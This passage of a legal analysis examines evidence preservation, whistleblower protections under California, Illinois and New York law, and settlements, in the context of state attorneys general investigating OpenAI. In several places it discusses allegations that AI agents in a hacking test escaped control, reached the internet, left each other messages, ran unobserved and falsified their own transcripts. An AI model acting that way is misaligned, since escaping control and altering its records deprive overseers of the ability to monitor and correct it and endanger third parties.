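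Running a test again can't always replace a lost environment. Models do not behave identically each time, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face have changed their systems since July, so a new test would not show what the agents did on 11 July. In a smaller dispute in 2024, OpenAI wiped search results that the news organizations had stored on one of its machines. OpenAI says a setup change the organizations requested caused the loss, and that they only needed to run their searches again. If that is right, the loss would not meet the third step of Rule 37(e), because new searches could replace the old results.

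OpenAI would probably not be sanctioned for the messages its staff wiped in early July either, because they were repairing a security problem before any outsider had been harmed, and the messages may be recoverable from the old storage. The transcripts that agents falsified raise a newer problem. The agents are OpenAI's software, so a state could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps when it let them edit their own records. For changes made before 20 July, OpenAI could answer that it did not yet have a duty to preserve evidence. Its answer would be much weaker if agents could still alter the evidence after that date.

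### The hardest categories to keep

The most difficult category in the Iowa Attorney General's letter is probably all materials about "any current or past" test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. This category grows with every new test. OpenAI could argue that keeping everything would be disproportionate and cite the attorneys general's own complaint about how much data the company's tests produce.

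The category on the unreleased model could be even larger. Read literally, "all materials relating in any way" to it would include its training data and every experiment run on it. Complaints about safeguards would take up much less space but be harder to find, because employees might have made them in private messages or conversation.

A court would probably not hold OpenAI to the literal wording. The 2015 commentary on Rule 37 treats proportionality as a factor in deciding whether a party took reasonable steps, and courts usually weigh the importance of the evidence against the cost of keeping it. OpenAI could reasonably keep everything from the ExploitGym tests between May and July 2026, including the model versions and staff messages. For older hacking tests that caused no trouble, it might keep the results, settings, alerts and a sample of transcripts.

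Sampling is riskier here than in the copyright case. A random sample can show roughly how often ChatGPT repeats news articles, but it is likely to miss rare events. If 80 of the losses of control that California alleges each happened in a separate test run, a random 1 percent sample of all runs would include fewer than one of them on average. OpenAI would need to keep every run that triggered an alert and sample only the others, and even that would miss an escape its monitors did not notice.

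OpenAI would also be wise to tell the states in writing what it does not plan to keep. It did this with the Times in a February 2024 letter, and the Times's long silence became one of OpenAI's better arguments. An attorney general who received such a letter could object immediately, while the data still existed.

### Rules that apply without a lawsuit

Some laws require AI companies to keep records even if nobody is likely to sue. Under SB 53, a frontier developer that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years. The California Legislature did not say when the five years begin, but the natural reading is that they begin on publication. The duty may be hard to enforce, because failing to keep this information is not on METR's list of violations that carry the act's penalty.

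Illinois will require large developers to keep the unredacted report of each yearly audit for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. METR's guide gives no separate retention period for New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

The American rules mostly require developers to keep finished documents. If OpenAI redacted a test result from a published report, SB 53 would require it to keep the result, but would not expressly require it to keep the underlying transcripts and logs. OpenAI could also delete the records of a test it never mentioned in a published document, unless it expected litigation or had promised in its frontier AI framework to keep them.

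This gap matters most in the weeks before anyone outside a company knows about a problem. If OpenAI had erased test logs after 30 days, as it does with deleted chats, the records of agents reaching the internet in late May 2026 would have been gone by the end of June, before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 would not have prevented the deletion, and the preservation duty would have applied only if a court read Florida's lawsuit as covering those logs.

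Lawmakers had considered a stronger rule. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. But both bills tied the requirement to a model's release or wider use, so they might not have covered a research prototype like the one in the July test.

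## OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblower laws that followed

If a test goes wrong inside a company, the state may not find out unless an employee reports it. Until 2024, OpenAI's contracts gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

### The 2024 dispute

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

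Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, but Vox then published corporate documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not use that power and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

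In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

In July, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule prohibits obstructing reports of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that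 it had already changed its exit agreements.

The rule applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding about OpenAI by early December 2026, so the complaint against it remains an allegation. The rule would be of limited use to an employee worried about a dangerous test, because it protects reports about securities violations. The employee would have to connect the test to something the company had told investors.

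### Who can use California's special protection

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI law to protect employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces its whistleblower provisions, which are sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code. The provisions apply to every frontier developer, but only large ones have to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

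The protection covers a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Coverage depends on an employee's work rather than job title. An engineer who runs hacking tests or investigates alerts from them would probably qualify, and one who makes ChatGPT respond faster probably would not. An engineer who maintains the internal software that agents use during a test is harder to classify, because that person might be the first to notice agents misusing it but have no formal responsibility for safety.

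The Labor Code defines critical safety incidents slightly more broadly than the part of SB 53 that requires companies to report them. The Labor Code definition includes the theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage, and it covers foundation models below the computing threshold for a frontier model. Someone who protects a smaller model's weights from theft could therefore be a covered employee, as long as their employer is a frontier developer.

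### What a covered employee can report, and to whom

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, public statements and incident reports

The employee does not have to be right about the danger or wait until someone gets hurt. But the danger has to meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a test that might expose a few thousand people's passwords would not meet it.

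The experts who advised California before SB 53 had suggested protecting anyone who reported in good faith, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. SB 53's "reasonable cause" standard is stricter because the employee needs facts that would persuade a sensible person, not just an honest belief.

The act protects reports to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists are not on this list, so section 1107.1 would not protect any OpenAI employees who were among Reuters' unnamed sources.

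The list also leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' incident reports. A covered employee who warned that office about a danger would have a weaker claim to protection under section 1107.1 than one who called the attorney general. Outside evaluators and the European Union's AI Office are not listed either, although the AI Office accepts whistleblower reports online.

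Employees who report to the attorney general can use an existing state hotline. Their reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.

### The ban on silencing contracts

Section 1107.1 prohibits a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The section would invalidate an agreement like the one described in the SEC complaint if the company used it to stop a safety tester from contacting federal officials or the attorney general.

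California's ban is less useful against the agreement that caused the 2024 dispute. A promise not to criticize a company mainly stops people from speaking in public, and the act does not protect public statements. The ban also refers to employees without mentioning former employees, so a company might argue that it does not cover someone who has left. A court could reject that argument because the person still worked there when the company entered into the contract.

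### The anonymous channel

A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns to the company anonymously. Each month, it must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report.

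These deadlines are long for a test in which events move quickly. If an OpenAI employee had used the channel in late May 2026 to report that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, the first update would have been due in late June. The company could have waited until late August to tell its directors, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face. The act sets only a minimum, so a careful company could tell its directors the same day.

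An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore report it anonymously and have no protection under the act if the company identified them.

The company must also tell covered employees about these rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing once a year. This requirement seems necessary. One employee of an American AI company told the AI Whistleblower Initiative that even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures felt uncomfortable, according to the group's paraphrase.

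### How a retaliation case would work

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though not necessarily the main reason. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose an engineer reports a danger in March and is laid off in April. A manager's email complaining about the report could be enough to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have laid the engineer off anyway, such as a layoff list from February that already included the engineer's name. It would probably struggle to prove this with a list from late March.

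The AI Whistleblower Initiative objects that employees rarely have access to the internal messages they need for the first step. It points out that in the European Union, the company must prove it did not retaliate. That rule is easier on employees, although in California they can demand the messages once they have sued.

A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. It has to grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. This test is easier to meet than the one Iowa faced against TikTok, which required the state to show irreparable harm. The company cannot suspend the order merely by appealing, but it can still discipline the employee for something unrelated.

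SB 53's civil penalty does not apply to retaliation, so a company that punishes a whistleblower mainly risks a lawsuit by that person. An employee who wins may recover legal fees.

### The older law for all California employees

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees of almost any kind of business who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They can report it to any government or law enforcement agency, which would include the Office of Emergency Services, or to people inside the company who can deal with it. SB 53 expressly keeps these rights for employees its special protection does not cover.

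Most of the courtroom advantages in section 1107.1, including its rules on the burden of proof, court orders and legal fees, come from this older law and the sections around it. SB 53 mainly added protection for warnings about danger, the anonymous reporting channel and the duty to notify safety staff of their rights.

The older law also became more useful when SB 53 took effect, because large developers now have a legal duty to follow their own safety frameworks. As METR explains, any California employee can report a suspected breach of a company's published safety policy as a violation of SB 53. For example, if a company's framework promised to monitor every hacking test, an accountant who discovered that the monitoring had stopped could report it.

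The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that section 1102.5 can protect an employee who tells a manager something the manager already knows. In that case, a nightclub owner had threatened a bartender who complained about unpaid wages. Under the ruling, an employee who complains that monitoring was missing from an AI test could be protected even if the manager who hears the complaint is the one who switched it off.

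The AI Whistleblower Initiative considers the penalties too small because the older law caps the civil penalty at $10,000 per employee for each violation, about one week's pay for someone earning $500,000 a year. An employee can also sue for lost earnings, which would usually matter much more, but even that might not make up for years of being unable to find another job in a small industry.

### What Illinois changed

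From 1 January 2027, Illinois will protect covered employees in much the same way as California. Its law uses the same definition of a covered employee and requires the same internal channel, monthly updates and notices. It also adds the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to the list of who can receive a report, which fills the gap in California's list.

SB 315 is weaker on enforcement. Its whistleblower section has no rules on legal fees, court orders or the burden of proof, and another section rules out private lawsuits over violations of the act. The penalties the attorney general can seek do not cover retaliation either. An employee who faced retaliation would therefore probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

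Illinois's general whistleblower law is broad. Changes in January 2025 extended it to reports made inside a company and to reports of substantial dangers to employees, public health or safety, according to Vedder Price's *Expanded Employee Whistleblower Protections Are in Effect in Illinois*. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in what they report. Retaliation includes any adverse action that would discourage a reasonable worker from reporting, according to the National Law Review. The attorney general can also sue employers under the law.

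SB 315 adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that bans retaliation against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect employees who go to the press or the public. The wording supports that reading, because the act's main protections specify officials and supervisors as recipients. But a court might hesitate to conclude that lawmakers gave employees of AI companies such an unusual right without mentioning journalists.

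The new sentence covers violations of the AI law, not dangers in general. Illinois law will not require companies to follow a framework until 2028, so employees will have fewer violations to report in the first year. They could still disclose a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident.

The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law, but it refers to reports made under section 30, while the whistleblower protections are in section 20. A court would probably correct the error, but an employee might want the legislature to fix it before trusting the state with a confidential report.

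### Why New York has no special protection

The RAISE Act will take effect without whistleblower provisions. An earlier version would have protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the company or the attorney general, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* adds that employees could have asked a court for an order against retaliation. Accounts differ on when lawmakers removed the section. Davis Polk also lists its absence as a notable difference from California's law.

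New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, makes this omission less serious than it may appear. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The employee can tell a supervisor or a public body, assist an official investigation, or refuse to take part. The law also covers former employees and independent contractors. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves these rights in place.

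New York employees must normally make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body (*NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025), a step California does not require. Exceptions apply, for example, when the danger is imminent and serious or when the employee reasonably expects a supervisor to destroy evidence.

### An engineer who learns that monitoring was off

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco learns that someone switched off monitoring during a hacking test. The test hurt nobody, and it is unclear whether the company broke any law. The engineer wants to tell a manager and then a state official.

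Section 1107.1 might apply if the engineer is responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer would have to explain how this test could have led to a catastrophe. A lack of monitoring would not be enough if the model was weak or had no way to reach the internet. The case would be much stronger if the model was good at hacking, had already escaped once and ran unobserved for several days. The Hugging Face attack makes an escape easier to believe, but its known damage was far below $1 billion, so the company could still argue that the danger was speculative.

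An engineer in another role would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected violation of law. The company's framework would be the best place to look for one. A clear promise to monitor hacking tests would give the engineer good grounds to report a violation, and so might a public statement that the company monitored all of them. If the company had promised to monitor tests only "as appropriate", reporting would be risky.

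Whistleblower claims are usually governed by the law of the state where the employee works, so Illinois and New York law probably would not protect someone who works in San Francisco. The Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act* defines an employer as one with at least one employee in the state, but a Chicago office would not normally bring a company's California staff under Illinois law. The table shows what would happen if the engineer worked in each place.

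| Workplace and role | Warning about a danger, with no suspected violation | Suspected violation of law |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, responsible for incident risk | Protected if there is reasonable cause to believe in a danger from a catastrophic risk | Protected with reasonable cause |
| San Francisco, any other role | Not protected by section 1102.5 | Protected with reasonable cause |
| Chicago, any role | Protected with a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger | Protected with a good-faith belief |
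| New York City, any role | Protected with a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Protected with a reasonable belief |

For most engineers, the two states that rely on general whistleblower law protect warnings about danger better than California does, because neither requires the danger to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in property. A company could still argue that a hacking test threatens computers and not public health or safety, so an engineer in either state should explain how an escaped AI agent might affect a hospital, for example.

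Employees of the same company may also have different protections depending on where they work. METR describes SB 53's protections as covering California-based employees, and Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state. An OpenAI safety researcher in Seattle or London might therefore not have the same rights as a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

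### What the fifteen attorneys general could do

The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories demanded protection for OpenAI's employees, but they have little power of their own to protect those who work in California. They don't enforce California's Labor Code, and their own states' whistleblower laws would rarely cover someone who works there.

They might not even be the safest officials to contact. In section 1107.1, "the Attorney General" means California's, so an engineer who warned Iowa about a catastrophic danger but did not suspect a violation of law would probably not be protected. An engineer who did suspect a violation would be more likely to be protected under section 1102.5, which covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" and does not limit this to California agencies.

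Section 1102.5 also prohibits an employer from retaliating because it believes that an employee has disclosed information or may do so. This could protect the people whom Alabama's August subpoena asked OpenAI to identify. If OpenAI dismissed one of them because it expected that person to cooperate with Alabama, the employee could have a claim even without having spoken to state officials. The employee would still need reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation.

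The attorneys general could also refer the engineer to California's attorney general, or use the information to write a more precise subpoena without naming the engineer. If one of them later settled with OpenAI, the agreement could include a promise not to punish any employee who reports a dangerous test, whether or not the test broke a law. The state could enforce that promise in court, unlike the demand in the letter.

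An employee in one of the fifteen states often has less protection than the engineer in San Francisco. Texas's whistleblower statute covers public employees. For private employees, the Texas Supreme Court created a narrow protection in *Sabine Pilot v. Hauck* (1985), a case brought by a deckhand who said he was fired for refusing to pump polluted water into the sea. It applies only to someone fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. An engineer in Austin who reported that monitoring was missing would not qualify.

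Alabama has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Pennsylvania's law mainly covers public employers and organizations that receive public money. Florida's law protects private employees, but it applies only to violations of law, and an employee normally has to notify the employer in writing before reporting to an agency. Florida courts have disagreed about whether the employer must actually have broken the law or whether it is enough that the employee reasonably believed it had.

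Other signatory states offer more protection. In *Palmer v. Brown* (1988), the Kansas Supreme Court allowed employees to sue if their employer fired them for reporting serious violations of rules on public health, safety and welfare. Montana generally requires a good reason to dismiss anyone who has completed a probationary period, so an engineer there could challenge a dismissal without proving that the test was dangerous or illegal.

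These differences weaken the attorneys general's position politically, though perhaps not legally. Several of them demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report harmful conduct, in cases where employers in their own states can lawfully punish the same reports. They could ask their legislatures to protect those reports, and New York's section 740 would be a reasonable model.

### Did late amendments leave out too many people?

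*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Lawmakers also removed protections for outside evaluators at the last minute, according to *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* by Abra Ganz, who leads research on AI whistleblowing at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

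The loss of protection for evaluators could be important because a developer can make an outside evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 does not give the evaluator a right to take an ignored warning to the company's board or a regulator. Ganz and Koch point out that this is true even when the evaluator thinks many people could die. Evaluators have fewer career reasons than employees to stay silent, although they may worry about losing access to the company's models.

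It is unclear whether the act covers contractors. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that it covers some of them, but because it refers only to employees, the lawyer would probably have to show that the contractor was really an employee under California law.

The main reply to the critics is that every employee in California can report a suspected violation of SB 53. Ganz and Koch accept this and welcome the act as an advance. A defender could add that people who work on safety are best able to judge whether a danger is catastrophic, and that a narrower group reduces the chance of someone disclosing trade secrets because of a misunderstanding.

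The reply is convincing for reports of violations but less so for reports of dangers. SB 53 prohibits few dangerous acts directly, so an employee outside the safety team may see something alarming that isn't a violation. Employees who maintain internal software, like those who rebuilt OpenAI's shared store in July, can discover a danger by accident. A company gains little if they must prove that safety is part of their job before they are protected for reporting it. The risk to trade secrets also seems manageable, because the act protects reports to officials and managers, not to the public.

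Ganz and Koch object more broadly to making employees responsible for revealing dangers that companies should have to report themselves. They cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't report how many people answered, and employees who were already worried may have been more likely to take part. But the result suggests that better legal protection will not help much unless the officials who receive reports understand them.

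### The federal bill and retaliation cases

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove much of the variation between states. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with a bipartisan group in May 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill. The act would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, certain security weaknesses, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

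The bill would protect the engineer in San Francisco even if the engineer was not responsible for safety and could not identify a broken law. It would cover reports to managers, federal agencies and Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employment contracts could not waive these rights.

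Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Some federal laws already protect whistleblowers, depending on what they report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Federal law also makes it a crime to deliberately harm someone's livelihood because they gave a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. That could protect an OpenAI employee who spoke to the FBI about the Hugging Face attack, although a prosecutor would have to prove that the company intended to retaliate.

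No retaliation lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and nobody can sue under the new Illinois provisions until they take effect. The closest example is a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robotics company Figure AI, filed against the company in California in November 2025. He alleged that Figure fired him after he warned that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance. His case depends on older law because SB 53 was not yet in force. His allegations do not appear to have led to a finding.

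The lack of lawsuits could mean that companies are obeying the law, or that employees are afraid to report, do not know their rights or settle privately. Better evidence should come from California's attorney general, who must publish anonymized information about covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027.

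## From allegation to finding: the Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

An employee's report of a dangerous test is an allegation, and it remains one when an attorney general repeats it in a press release. Most state investigations of companies end before a judge or jury makes a finding on such allegations. Texas's investigation of the AI company Pieces Technologies, which ended in a settlement, concerned the error rate the company had published for its own product.

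### The error rate Texas disputed

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarized patients' condition and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Texas alleged that the company's accuracy figures violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

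An error rate that low is hard to check. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. The rate also depends on what counts as severe. A product could make small mistakes in many of its summaries and still have very few severe ones.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement published by Alder, editor of The HIPAA Journal, the company said it had reported its error rates under an independently developed system that classified errors by severity, and that the industry had no common system. The two sides may therefore have disagreed as much about what the rates meant as about whether Pieces had calculated them correctly.

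### What the assurance settled

Texas and Pieces signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise about future conduct that has to be filed with a Texas court for approval. Pieces made four main promises, which last for five years:

- to explain how it defined and calculated any accuracy figure in its advertising, or else have an independent auditor substantiate the figure
- to make no false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy or how it measures it
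- to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably discover
- to answer the attorney general's written questions about its compliance within 30 days

Pieces paid no civil penalty, although the act allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024). In late August 2024, the two sides asked a court to approve the assurance, and Rangel expected approval within weeks (*Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, 2024).

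The assurance did not settle whether the advertised figures were false. Section 17.58 of the *Texas Business and Commerce Code* (FindLaw) provides that an assurance is not an admission of an earlier violation. Texas can reopen the matter at any time, and anyone else with a claim can still sue. But if Pieces breaks one of its promises, the breach is "prima facie evidence" of a violation, so Texas would win on that point unless Pieces rebutted it. For example, if Pieces advertised a new error rate in 2027 with no explanation and no audit, Texas could rely on the advertisement and the assurance without first proving that the rate was wrong.

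The attorney general's announcement gave a different impression. He wrote in one paragraph that his investigation had "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", and in the next that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". The more cautious wording is closer to what the state could support, because the investigators worked for one side of the dispute and no judge had heard Pieces' side. Pieces complained that the announcement was "wholly inconsistent with" the assurance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company also argued that the assurance never mentioned safety and that nothing showed any risk to the public, though nobody had ruled on that last claim either.

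Similar terms could work for a frontier developer that publishes its safety test results. The state could require the developer to explain its numbers without having to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How much each step proves

In most civil cases, including most consumer protection cases, the state has to prove its claims by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning they are more likely true than not. A few civil issues require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the evidence made it 60 percent likely that a company had misled its customers, a state should win an ordinary civil case but would lose under either of the higher standards.

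None of these standards applies until someone neutral weighs the evidence.

| Step | Who has decided what | Standard of proof | Use in a later case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | The attorney general has decided what to tell the public | None | Little or none as proof of wrongdoing |
| Preservation letter | The attorney general thinks a lawsuit is possible | None | Can show that the company knew it had to keep evidence |
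| Subpoena | The attorney general has decided to investigate | Suspicion is enough | Proves no violation, but the documents and testimony it produces may be evidence |
| Complaint | The attorney general has decided to sue | The state's lawyers need a reasonable basis for their claims | The allegations are not evidence, but anything the company admits in its answer can be |
| Settlement without admission | Both sides have agreed to stop fighting | None | Generally cannot prove the original claim |
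| Consent judgment | The two sides have agreed on terms and a judge has approved them | No proof of the allegations; the judge reviews the terms | A court can punish a breach, but the company can usually still dispute the facts against someone else |
| Contested judgment | A judge or jury has decided the disputed facts | Usually more likely than not | May prevent the company from disputing the same issue again |

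Federal Rule of Evidence 408 and similar state rules prevent a party from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. Judges can admit a settlement for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased. The Texas assurance is unusual because a statute gives a later breach of it special weight as evidence.

When a regulator wins a contested case, other people can sometimes use the court's findings against the same company in later lawsuits. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had already proved to a judge that a company misled its shareholders, and the US Supreme Court allowed the shareholders to rely on that finding in their own lawsuit without proving it again. A finding can be reused this way only if the issue is the same, the first court needed to decide it, and the company had a fair chance to defend itself. A consent judgment ordinarily does not have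 this effect because nobody has contested the facts.

States apply this rule differently. Florida generally requires the parties to be the same in both cases, so a family suing OpenAI there probably could not rely on a finding from the attorney general's lawsuit.

### Two New Mexico cases that reached a verdict

New Mexico took Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to trial twice in 2026, once over children's safety and once over privacy.

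The state filed the child-safety case in December 2023, alleging that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were and designed them in ways that exposed children to sexual exploitation and other harm. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that exploited children's inexperience (Fortune, 2026).

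New Mexico had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 teenagers who used Meta's platforms each month. The jury applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to 37,500 users on each of two counts, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). That makes 75,000 violations and $375 million in penalties. The judge had told jurors to count only people under 18 who used a platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been.

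Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he ruled on 6 August that the "weight of the evidence" showed Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing factor in the state's youth mental health crisis. He heard experts from both sides and explained whom he believed. Meta's witnesses argued that scientific studies did not definitively establish the harm, but he thought they left out too much relevant evidence. He also relied on the jury's verdict when he ordered Meta to give users clearer information about risks.

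Part of Biedscheid's order requires Meta to change its AI chatbots to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with them. Meta had seemed surprised that people did not use the chatbots as intended, but Biedscheid thought a company should expect users to misuse them.

He refused some of the state's other requests for reasons that could matter to the states suing OpenAI. He rejected an independent monitor because the state's account of what the monitor would check, and by what standard, was "extremely vague". Florida's request for "independent safety guardrails" is open to the same criticism. He also noted that New Mexico courts can restrain an activity if it is highly probable that it will lead to a nuisance, but not if the danger is uncertain. California courts apply their own law, but OpenAI will probably make a similar argument about attacks that have not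 happened.

Meta's total bill in the case came to $942 million, including a $567 million fund to reduce the harm, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta said after the jury's verdict that it would appeal. The changes Biedscheid ordered last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, according to *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion* in the newsletter *overturned*. The findings stand unless an appeals court overturns them. Appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on facts but review questions of law afresh.

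New Mexico's privacy case, filed in 2021, grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. On 25 September 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew wrote that Facebook had continued to make privacy promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. A state that accused OpenAI of deception could make much the same use of warnings that OpenAI's staff saw.

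The jury in the privacy case counted about 43.9 million violations by multiplying the number of statements by their potential audience in the state. Mathew calculated a maximum penalty of about $219.5 billion and reduced it to $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation. The jury's count implies an average audience of about 1.7 million people per statement, although Facebook had only 1.4 million active users in New Mexico in 2020.

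Meta told ABC News that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones (*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, 2026) that the company had a good argument for a smaller penalty, because the state had not proved that particular people saw the statements. An appeals court could accept that argument and still uphold the finding that the statements were misleading.

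Most other states settled. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay more than $17 billion and change its platforms to resolve claims about children, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). The agreement also resolved the Cambridge Analytica claims of 46 states and two territories for about $459 million. Kint criticizes those states in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (2026) for giving up even claims based on facts nobody knows yet. They received less than $10 million each on average for the privacy claims, while New Mexico won $25 billion. But New Mexico's attorney general thinks the appeal could take three or four years, and the state may end up with far less.

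### Why companies settle without admitting anything

A company that admits wrongdoing to one state gives evidence to every other state and private plaintiff with a similar claim. If it goes to trial and loses, other plaintiffs may be able to use the finding, as Parklane's shareholders did. A settlement without admission avoids both problems. It also saves legal fees and can keep internal records out of a public trial, which would matter to a company that doesn't want to reveal how it tests its models.

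States have their own reasons to accept these terms. They can lose at trial, and their lawyers have other cases. Texas obtained five years of promises from Pieces without having to prove the company's error rate.

When a case settles, the public may never learn whether the accusation was true. In 2011 a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the SEC and Citigroup because he had no proven or admitted facts with which to judge it. An appeals court overturned him in 2014, reasoning that consent decrees, unlike trials, are mainly about pragmatism rather than truth. That rule is sensible because courts could not try every case. It also means that a large payment is weak evidence of guilt, since a company may pay to avoid a small chance of a much larger loss.

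### A close reading of Alabama's press release

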